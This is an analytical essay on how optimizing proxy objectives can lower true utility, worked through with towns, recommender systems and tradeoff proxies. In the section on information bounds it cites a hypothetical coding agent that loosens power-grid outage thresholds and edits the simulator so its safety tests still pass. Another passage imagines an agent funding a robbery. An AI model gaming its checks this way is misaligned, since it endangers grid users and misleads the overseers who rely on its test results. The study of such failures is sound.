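Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that Theorem 1 isn't surprising, and that the state it describes "may not even be suboptimal". Neth gives a simple example. Suppose true utility is 2x + y, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy includes only x. The machine moves as much as it can from y to x. Each unit it moves adds two points of true utility and subtracts one, so the machine's choice is also the best one for people. If y can't go below zero, true utility is 10. If y could fall to −1,000, x would rise to 1,005 and true utility would be 1,010.

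The potter, too, would make no jugs whether or not the objective included them. An examiner who finds an omitted variable at its limit should therefore ask where it would be if the objective included everything people care about. If it would be at the same limit, the omission did no harm.

### How far true utility can fall

Another of Neth's examples has two attributes, which we can think of as the happiness, x, and beauty, y, of a town. True utility is x + y, and the constraint is

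2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each further unit of happiness or beauty takes twice as many resources as the one before. If neither can be negative, the best state has both at 3.32, for a total true utility of 6.64. A planner whose proxy is happiness alone raises happiness to 4.25 and lets beauty fall to zero, so true utility is 4.25.

The loss is larger if the town can become uglier than zero.

| Lowest possible beauty | Happiness at the proxy's maximum | True utility |
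|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −2 | 4.30 | 2.30 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Happiness cannot exceed 4.32, the level that would use the whole budget. Yet the planner keeps giving up beauty for smaller and smaller gains in happiness.

Theorem 2 identifies the problems in which this happens. It depends on a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*, which holds if, for every number u, the set of affordable states with a true utility of at least u is compact when the lower bounds are ignored. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction either exceeds the budget or brings true utility below u. The town meets the condition. Neither attribute can exceed 4.32, so if the two add up to at least u, neither can be below u − 4.32.

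Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness holds if and only if the following is true:

*For every level u, every continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it names and omits at least one, and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that, if the lower bound of k is below B, maximizing the proxy eventually brings true utility to u or less.*

If the proxy keeps returning to its highest value without settling there, true utility also keeps falling to the same low level, but it may recover in between.

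In the theorem, the number B comes after u, the proxy and k, so it can depend on all three. In the town, bringing true utility below zero requires a lower bound on beauty of about −4.32, and bringing it below −95 requires one of about −99.32. No single lower bound lets true utility fall below every level, because true utility rises with every attribute and so can't be lower than its value when all of them are at their lower bounds. In the town with both bounds at zero, for example, it can't go below zero.

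Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, describe the result as giving conditions under which leaving out one attribute always ends in catastrophe. One condition is that the attribute can fall far enough, which depends on the world rather than the proxy. Neth's restatement is weaker than the original in one respect, because it provides a suitable B for at least one omitted attribute, while the original provides one for every omitted attribute.

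The main half of the proof reuses the argument for Theorem 1. It ignores the lower bound on k and considers the feasible states with true utility of at least u. If there are none, true utility is already below u. Otherwise, compactness ensures that one of them, s, has the highest proxy value in the group. Let B be the value of k at s. If the lower bound on k is below B, the machine can lower k slightly from B, use the freed resources to increase a named attribute, and reach a state with a higher proxy value than s. No state with true utility of at least u has a proxy value that high, so true utility must be below u once the machine exceeds the proxy value at s.

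Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if Compactness fails, someone can choose a proxy, and a route to maximizing it, such that true utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

### Diminishing returns on each unit of budget

Compactness is hard to check directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a more familiar condition that implies it. They define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

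where sᵢ is the amount of attribute i. This is the true utility gained per unit of budget spent on the attribute. By their Proposition 1, Compactness holds if

- the sensitivity of each attribute never rises as the attribute grows, and approaches zero,
- U and C are each a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute, and
- an extra unit of any attribute always costs at least some fixed amount.

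Suppose two sisters share $10,000. A sister with no money has one unit of hardship. Each extra $1,000 halves her hardship, and each $1,000 she loses, even if it puts her in debt, doubles it. True utility is minus their total hardship, and the proxy is the older sister's bank balance. An even split leaves a total hardship of about 0.06. If the younger sister can't borrow, the optimizer gives the older one everything, and the total is 1.001. If the younger sister can borrow $5,000, the optimizer gives that to the older one too, and the total is 32. If she can borrow $10,000, the total is 1,024.

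The loss has no limit because each transfer helps the older sister less than the previous transfer did and hurts the younger sister more. In the example with a true utility of 2x + y, each transfer gained the same two points, so the machine never began to do harm.

The second requirement excludes attributes whose values depend on one another. A left shoe is worth little without a right one, so the value of a pair isn't a sum of two separate terms. The NeurIPS reviewer called this requirement "an incredibly strong assumption". The assumption isn't always necessary, because Proposition 1 gives only one way to guarantee Compactness. The town fails the third requirement, since each unit of beauty takes almost no resources when beauty is far below zero, but it still satisfies Compactness.

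According to the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI alignment research, the machine does more harm than good if the requirements of Proposition 1 hold and the attributes can fall low enough. Rohin Shah, who runs the newsletter, welcomed the paper as a formal version of Russell's point that things people forget to specify will "usually" go to extremes. But we can't infer from the model what usually happens, because it assumes that all attributes compete for the same budget.

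### A recommender system with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its attributes are advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content, and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, a limit that represents finite attention and screen space. Because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, the designers name only revenue and engagement.

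If the proxy is the sum of the attributes it includes, the machine divides the budget equally among them and leaves the other attributes at zero.

| Attributes named | Final state | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| One | (10, 0, 0, 0) | 10 |
| Two | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 |
| Three | (5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0) | 17.3 |
| Four | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

In the simulation, the system starts with high diversity and well-being. When only two attributes are named, true utility rises at first, levels off and then drops. Users end up worse off than at the start, whichever two attributes are named.

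Whether an extreme value does harm depends on where the attributes start. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 and the other two attributes at 6, for a true utility of 16. Naming two attributes in the objective then lowers true utility to 14.1, but naming three raises it to 17.3, even though the fourth attribute still goes to zero. If all four attributes start at 3, for a true utility of 12, naming two is enough to raise it.

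Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell attribute the losses to Theorem 2, but their cost function doesn't quite meet its assumptions. The theorem requires cost to rise with every attribute, and a sum of squares does so only above zero. Lowering diversity from −2 to −3 would raise its square from 4 to 9, using up part of the budget instead of freeing it.

As a result, the machine would stop at zero even if diversity and well-being could fall to −100. With two attributes named, true utility would still end at 14.1, so the loss in this example is real but limited. The machine pushes diversity to an extreme only if zero is the lowest possible value, since the same final state is an interior optimum for diversity if it can be negative.

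### Two objections to Compactness

Neth argues that Compactness is in one way too weak to explain why maximizing proxies does harm. The town satisfies Compactness, but if happiness and beauty both start at 2, for a total of 4, the planner who maximizes happiness raises the total to 4.25. Beauty can't go below zero, so the planner has to stop before doing any net harm. Theorem 2 describes the harm that would result if the lower bound were low enough, which it may not be for a given town.

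Compactness can even hold when the proxy leads to the best possible state. Adapting another of Neth's examples, suppose beauty is more expensive, so that the constraint is

2ˣ + 2ʸ⁺³ ≤ 20

and true utility is 2x + y. With no beauty, happiness can reach 3.58, for a true utility of 7.17. The first unit of beauty uses so much of the budget that happiness falls to 2 and true utility to 5. The best state has no beauty in it, and a planner who forgot about beauty would find that state anyway.

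Neth's other objection is that Compactness is too strong, because it rules out any true utility with a lower bound. If nothing can be worse than some level u, then every feasible state is worth at least u. The set of states worth at least u then includes states in which some attribute is arbitrarily far below zero, so it is unbounded and Compactness fails. Yet a proxy can plainly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth adds that unbounded utilities cause other problems for choice under uncertainty.

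The floor makes little difference. Suppose we put the town's total, x + y, through a sigmoid, so that true utility always lies between 0 and 1. The best state now scores 0.9987 and the proxy's state 0.986. People still rank every pair of states the same way, and the planner makes the same mistake, but Compactness no longer holds. The condition therefore depends on the numbers we attach to people's preferences as well as on the preferences themselves.

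### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions to replace Compactness, each of which combines with Theorem 1 to give a short argument.

*Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state that maximizes true utility has at least one omitted attribute above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, the machine settles only where all the omitted attributes are at their lower bounds. Under Minimal Balance, then, it can't settle at one of the best states, and maximizing the proxy leaves people worse off than they could have been. The original town meets the condition because beauty, an omitted attribute, is 3.32 in its best state, which is above the lower bound.

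*Actual Balance* compares the outcome with the starting state. It holds if some omitted attribute starts above its lower bound and every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. The machine ends in such a state, so it leaves people worse off than before. In the town, the highest possible total without beauty is 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds if both attributes start at 3, for a total of 6, but fails if both start at 2, for a total of 4.

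Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance. The best feasible state is at least as good as the start, so the attribute in question can't be at its lower bound in that state. The reverse isn't true, as the town that starts at (2, 2) shows.

Actual Balance depends only on how people rank states, and Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best. Compactness depends more on how we measure true utility. It still holds if we multiply true utility by a positive number or add a constant, but not if we stretch or squeeze the scale unevenly, as the sigmoid does.

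Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing attributes to people bargaining over a budget. Optimizing the proxy gives the best deal for the people in the room, who stand for the attributes it includes, whereas a good deal for everyone would usually give something to the people outside too. This is persuasive when returns diminish. But Minimal Balance fails if utility and cost are both linear and the attributes share one budget, because some best state then spends all the spare budget on a single attribute, and optimizing a proxy that names only that attribute loses nothing.

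Actual Balance is a stronger condition, and in simple cases it comes close to assuming what it is supposed to prove. The town has only one omitted attribute, and the best state without beauty is the one the planner chooses, so Actual Balance there only restates the claim that the planner makes things worse.

It is still useful, because people can often judge whether it holds without knowing how the optimizer works. Neth's example is an academic department that maximizes its number of publications. If no quantity of insignificant papers would be as good as the department's current research, and significance competes with quantity for researchers' time, the policy will end badly. Similarly, someone who knows the dam's valley may be able to judge, without seeing the software, whether every way of using the water that leaves the river dry would be worse than the present arrangement.

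### Measuring the loss

The two comparisons also give two measures of harm. Neth defines *ideal proxy loss* as the highest feasible true utility minus the true utility of the state the proxy leads to, and *actual proxy loss* as the true utility of the starting state minus that same amount. Ideal proxy loss is positive under Minimal Balance, and actual proxy loss is positive under Actual Balance.

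The town's ideal loss is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.40, wherever it starts. Its actual loss is 1.75 if it starts at (3, 3) and −0.25 (a gain) if it starts at (2, 2). The actual loss can never exceed the ideal loss, because no starting state is better than the best one. If several states tie for the highest proxy, Neth suggests using the one with the lowest true utility, which gives the worst case.

The ideal loss is the most value that people should give up to replace the proxy with the true objective, for example by surveying residents about beauty. If the survey reduces the town's total by one point, the town ends up with 5.64, compared with 4.25 under the proxy. But this comparison doesn't settle whether the survey is worth doing, since the town could also leave things as they are.

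| Option | Starting from (3, 3) | Starting from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave things alone | 6 | 4 |
| Maximize happiness only | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Maximize true utility, survey costs 1 | 5.64 | 5.64 |
| Maximize true utility, survey costs 2.5 | 4.14 | 4.14 |

A town that starts at (3, 3) should do nothing unless the survey costs less than 0.64 points. A town that starts at (2, 2) should pay for the survey if it costs one point and use the proxy if the survey costs 2.5 points. An examiner who looks only at the ideal loss would recommend the one-point survey to both towns, though it would leave the town at (3, 3) worse off.

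These subtractions require more than a ranking of states, because a point has to mean the same thing everywhere on the scale and the survey's cost has to be in the same units.

### How long the harm takes

Theorem 1 describes where the machine settles, and Theorem 2 describes what eventually happens to true utility. Neither covers how soon this happens. Neth's conditions rely on Theorem 1, so they have the same limitation. Estimating the speed requires further assumptions about the path the machine takes.

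Suppose the town starts at (3, 3) with some budget left over. The planner spends this first, which raises happiness to 3.58 and true utility to 6.58. After that, more happiness requires less beauty, and true utility falls. When happiness reaches 4 and beauty has fallen to 2, true utility is back at 6, and any further loss of beauty leaves the town worse off than when it started. The town reaches this point about four years after the spare budget is gone if beauty falls by 10% a year, or about 40 years after if it falls by 1% a year. The end state and what the theorems imply about it are the same in both cases.

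On other routes, true utility can fall from the start, because the model allows a machine to destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a named one. To rule this out, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have to assume that the machine doesn't waste resources.

Experiments can measure rates for particular systems. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much a language model's answers improve when an optimizer chooses them using a reward model trained on M comparisons. The improvement grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, up to a limit that grew only as the square root of log M. Doubling the improvement therefore takes about four times the divergence, as long as the reward model has enough data. There is no reason to expect the same rate in a different kind of system, such as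 a dam or a town.

Both papers discuss the remedy of revising the proxy as the world changes, but the timing matters. The town's planner would have to revise it before beauty falls below 2, but would get no warning from the proxy, because happiness keeps rising all the way to 4.25.

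## Testing whether naming every variable prevents extremes

The town's planner could add beauty to the objective, but would then have to decide how much beauty is worth compared with happiness. Neth notes that a proxy can depend on everything that true utility depends on and still weigh those things wrongly. Cross and colleagues call such a proxy a *tradeoff proxy* if it rises with every attribute. Because a tradeoff proxy omits nothing, omission can't be the cause of any extreme it leads to.

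### The same wrong weights on two frontiers

Suppose true utility is 2a + b and neither attribute can be negative. The designers name both attributes but reverse the weights, which makes the proxy a + 2b.

If a + b can't exceed 10, the optimizer can trade each unit of a for a unit of b, which has twice the weight in the proxy. It trades away all of a and ends at (0, 10), where true utility is 10. The best state is (10, 0), where true utility is 20, so the wrong weights lose half the value.

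If the constraint is instead a² + b² ≤ 100, each attribute still ranges from 0 to 10, but the frontier is curved, so each further unit of b takes more of a than the one before. The optimizer stops at about (4.5, 8.9), where another unit of b would take two units of a. True utility there is 17.9, only a fifth less than the 22.4 at the best state.

| Objective | Choice and true utility if a + b ≤ 10 | Choice and true utility if a² + b² ≤ 100 |
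|---|---|---|
| 2a + b (true utility) | (10, 0), 20 | (8.9, 4.5), 22.4 |
| a + 2b | (0, 10), 10 | (4.5, 8.9), 17.9 |
| a only | (10, 0), 20 | (10, 0), 20 |
| b only | (0, 10), 10 | (0, 10), 10 |

On the flat frontier, even the true objective sends one attribute to zero, as in the potter's problem, so an extreme occurs whether or not an attribute is omitted. On the curved frontier, neither attribute reaches a limit when the objective includes both, but an omitted attribute goes to zero.

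Omitting an attribute can still be a smaller mistake than weighting the attributes wrongly. A proxy that leaves out b does better on both frontiers than one that includes both attributes with their weights reversed.

As in the town example, the loss on the flat frontier grows if an attribute can fall below zero. If a could fall to −1,000, maximizing the proxy a + 2b would reduce true utility to −990. On the curved frontier, as in the recommender system example, this lower limit would not change the choice.

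### A small error with the worst possible result

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which a fairly small error turns the best plan into the worst. An agent moves between three states. In the first, it earns nothing and takes a long time to leave. In the second, it loses one point per step but can reach the third, a goal with a large reward. It then returns to the first.

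Suppose the goal is worth 20 points and leaving the first state takes 100 steps on average. A round trip then takes 102 steps and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step. If the proxy gives the second state one point instead of minus one, the agent can collect one point per step by staying there forever. The round trip earns only about 0.21 per step under the proxy, so the agent stays. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the lowest possible.

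The proxy gives every state a reward, and only one of these rewards is wrong. The average reward is linear in the shares of time the agent spends in each state, and the possible shares form a triangle. The triangle is very flat because the agent can spend only about 1% of its time at the goal. A slight change in the rewards can therefore move the best point to another corner.

Errors like this can arise when an algorithm learns from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. An algorithm that treats the choice as a matter of taste would reward eating vegetables as an end, when the person values it only as a means to health.

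### The worst state a tradeoff proxy can choose

A state is *Pareto-optimal* if no feasible state has more of one attribute without having less of another. For a bounded feasible set, counting its edges as feasible, Theorem 6.1 of Cross and colleagues states that for any level η below the best possible true utility:

*Some tradeoff proxy takes expected true utility to η or below in the limit of optimization, whatever the optimizer and starting distribution, if and only if some Pareto-optimal state is worth η or less.*

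One half of the proof uses the feasible state that a tradeoff proxy scores highest. This state must be Pareto-optimal, because the proxy would give a higher score to any feasible state with more of one attribute and no less of the rest. Some optimizer will go straight to this state, so if every optimizer ends at a state worth η or less, this one is worth η or less.

The other half builds a proxy for any Pareto-optimal state we choose. The states with at least as much of every attribute as the chosen state form a region that touches the feasible set only at that state. With two attributes, we can draw a rounded L-shaped curve around this region that also touches the feasible set only there. A proxy that is constant along this curve and rises beyond it has its maximum over the feasible set at the chosen state.

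In the worked example, the Pareto-optimal state with the lowest true utility is (0, 10) on both frontiers, so the theorem gives the same worst case of 10 for each. On the curved frontier, no proxy with fixed positive weights has its maximum exactly at that state, but b + a³/1,000 does. This proxy always rises with a, but so slowly near zero that a small amount of a never makes up for the lost b. The theorem therefore doesn't reflect how much more damage the reversed weights do on the flat frontier.

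Cross and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that buys a restaurant's ingredients on a fixed budget. The agent cares about the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but better ingredients mean fewer meals. One Pareto-optimal state has the most meals and no satisfaction, so an agent can maximize a proxy that rises with satisfaction and still leave customers with none. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the same work, adds that a real agent with only these two goals might fund a robbery of a wealthier restaurant.

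Naming every attribute guarantees that the optimizer moves toward a Pareto-optimal state. This helps most when the attributes don't compete. If a and b can each reach 10 independently, the only Pareto-optimal state is (10, 10), and every tradeoff proxy leads there, however wrong its weights. If the proxy included only a, the tie-breaking rule would determine b.

### A proxy that is right almost everywhere

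Designers could also try to match true utility directly, without listing attributes, and test the proxy on many states. Cross and colleagues describe two trains approaching a junction with two switches. If both trains turn, they crash. A proxy can score three of the four settings correctly and still lead an optimizer to choose the crash if it scores that setting highest. With 20 switches there would be about a million settings, and wrongly scoring one bad setting highest would cause the same failure.

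Their Theorem 5.1 extends this to worlds in which the state varies continuously within limits and true utility is a continuous function from 0 to 1. Suppose a proxy passes a test if its error exceeds α on less than a fraction β of the sampled states. For any α and β above zero, some proxy passes the test and still drives true utility to its minimum in the limit.

The proof adds a thin spike to the proxy at the worst state. Suppose the state is a number x from 0 to 1 and true utility equals x. Let the proxy also equal x, but cap it at 0.99. As x falls from 0.0001 to 0, however, the proxy climbs steeply to 1. Its only maximum is now at the worst state, yet a test on 1,000 random states has about a 90% chance of missing the spike. The full proof also adds a downward spike elsewhere so that the proxy still covers the whole scale from 0 to 1.

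A proxy that is accurate at every state would prevent this. If its error never exceeds α, it can overrate the chosen state by at most α and underrate the best one by at most α, so the loss is at most 2α. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* accepts that such a guarantee would exclude the worst outcomes but doubts that anyone could provide it, because a change in one tiny region can break it.

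The theorem proves only that a catastrophic proxy exists. Cross and colleagues call their spike "not particularly natural" and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To estimate the risk, they would need a probability for each proxy that training might produce. They considered giving simpler proxies higher probabilities, but a proxy's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and the choice of language could make the estimated probability of catastrophe almost one or almost zero.

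The gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers suggests that learned objectives can have something like spikes, though ordinary training rarely finds them.

Whether optimizing a proxy helps or harms depends partly on how common large errors in the proxy are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes results for proxies that differ from the goal by a random error. If very large values are more common in the goal than in the error, selecting for higher proxy values keeps helping. As large errors become more common, further selection becomes useless and then harmful.

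### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund and colleagues, gives the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid and is rewarded for few outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers could correct either problem once they knew about it, but there may be too many such problems to list in advance.

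The paper examines how many bits of information about people's preferences an objective must contain to be safe. It assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the policy that scores highest on its proxy objective. It compares the result with two baselines. The first is the best *uninformed policy*, chosen without knowing the environment or what people want. For example, an untrained robot falls over and does little harm. The second is a capable agent whose objective is unrelated to what people want, which may rearrange the world in ways nobody would like. The paper defines a catastrophe as an average true reward below some threshold t, which lies between the average true rewards of the two baselines.

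Their Theorem 1 implies that avoiding a catastrophe requires at least

(1/p) × [t log₂(t/z) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − z))]

bits. Here z is the average true reward from the best unrelated objective plus half its standard deviation. For each outcome, we can ask how likely a capable agent would be to achieve it if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The largest of these probabilities is p.

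The bracket grows as good outcomes become rarer and harder to identify. The factor 1/p appears because the designers don't know which outcomes will be possible, so the objective has to identify enough good outcomes that the agent can probably achieve at least one.

With t = 0.5 and z = 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is not prohibitive. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suppose that specifying one outcome takes terabytes and that the objective must cover millions or billions of outcomes. The conclusion depends heavily on guesses like these.

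It also depends on two independence assumptions. The first is that the reward for each outcome is independent of the rewards for all the others, so someone who learns that blacking out one city is bad learns nothing about blacking out the next. The second is that what people want is independent of what is achievable, though people probably learn to want some things because they can get them.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption rules out generalizing, and they prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups. Rewards are equal within a group and independent between groups, and p becomes the chance of reaching the most achievable group. They argue that this barely helps if the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible. But a group could contain the many ways to keep a power grid running, at least one of which will work in most environments.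 If p for that group is ½, the requirement in the numerical example falls from 4 million bits to 8.

### Why less optimization can do better

Another theorem in the same paper doesn't need the independence assumptions. The agent starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies, then optimizes a proxy with strength λ and a KL penalty for departing from that random choice. The theorem requires a finite number of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the starting policies differ in true value. Under those conditions, optimizing some proxy at some λ above zero does better on average than the best uninformed policy, however few bits the proxy may contain.

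The proof builds the proxy by adding random noise to η times the true reward, where η is small. When λ is close to zero, the noise favors no policy on average, but the true reward term favors better policies. Average true value therefore rises at a rate equal to η times the variance in true value among the starting policies.

For example, suppose one of two policies is worth 1 and the other 0, and nobody knows which is which. Choosing at random gives 0.5 on average, with a variance of 0.25. If η is 0.1, then λ = 0.1 adds only about 0.0025. The theorem guarantees some improvement, but the improvement may be tiny, and other proxies may not provide any.

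The proxy with the spike shows a larger benefit. Suppose every x from 0 to 1 is equally likely before optimization, and x has the same kind of penalty.

| Strength of optimization, λ | Chance of landing in the spike | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| 500 | 0.25% | 0.99 |
| 2,000 | 99.96% | 0.0004 |

The proxy's average rises from 0.99 to almost 1 between the last two rows, so the collapse can't be detected by watching the proxy. Neth suggests stopping when true utility starts to fall. This requires knowing only whether things are getting better or worse, but people may find out late, or be unable to tell whether the optimizer or something else, such as a natural disaster, caused the decline.

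### What this adds to Russell's claim

In his reply to Pinker, Russell attributed the danger to terms missing from an objective. The work on tradeoff proxies extends his warning to objectives that include every term, because optimizing one could still do great harm if the terms were badly weighted.

Harm can also occur without extremes. On the curved frontier, reversing the weights loses a fifth of the value, even though neither attribute is at a limit. If the worst state in the spike example were x = 0.5, optimizing a proxy that spikes there would set x to the exact middle of its range.

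But none of these results supports the "often" in Russell's sentence. The theorems about tradeoff proxies and spikes show what can happen, and the information bound relies on assumptions that real preferences are unlikely to meet. Nobody has used these results to estimate how many of the objectives people write lead to extremes.

An examiner can still test a particular objective by changing its weights and running the optimizer again. With the proxy a + 2b on the flat frontier, raising the weight on a from 1 to 1.9 changes nothing, but raising it to 2.1 moves a from 0 to 10. On the curved frontier, raising the weight from 1.9 to 2.1 moves a only from 6.9 to 7.2, so the designers don't need to be nearly as certain about the weights.
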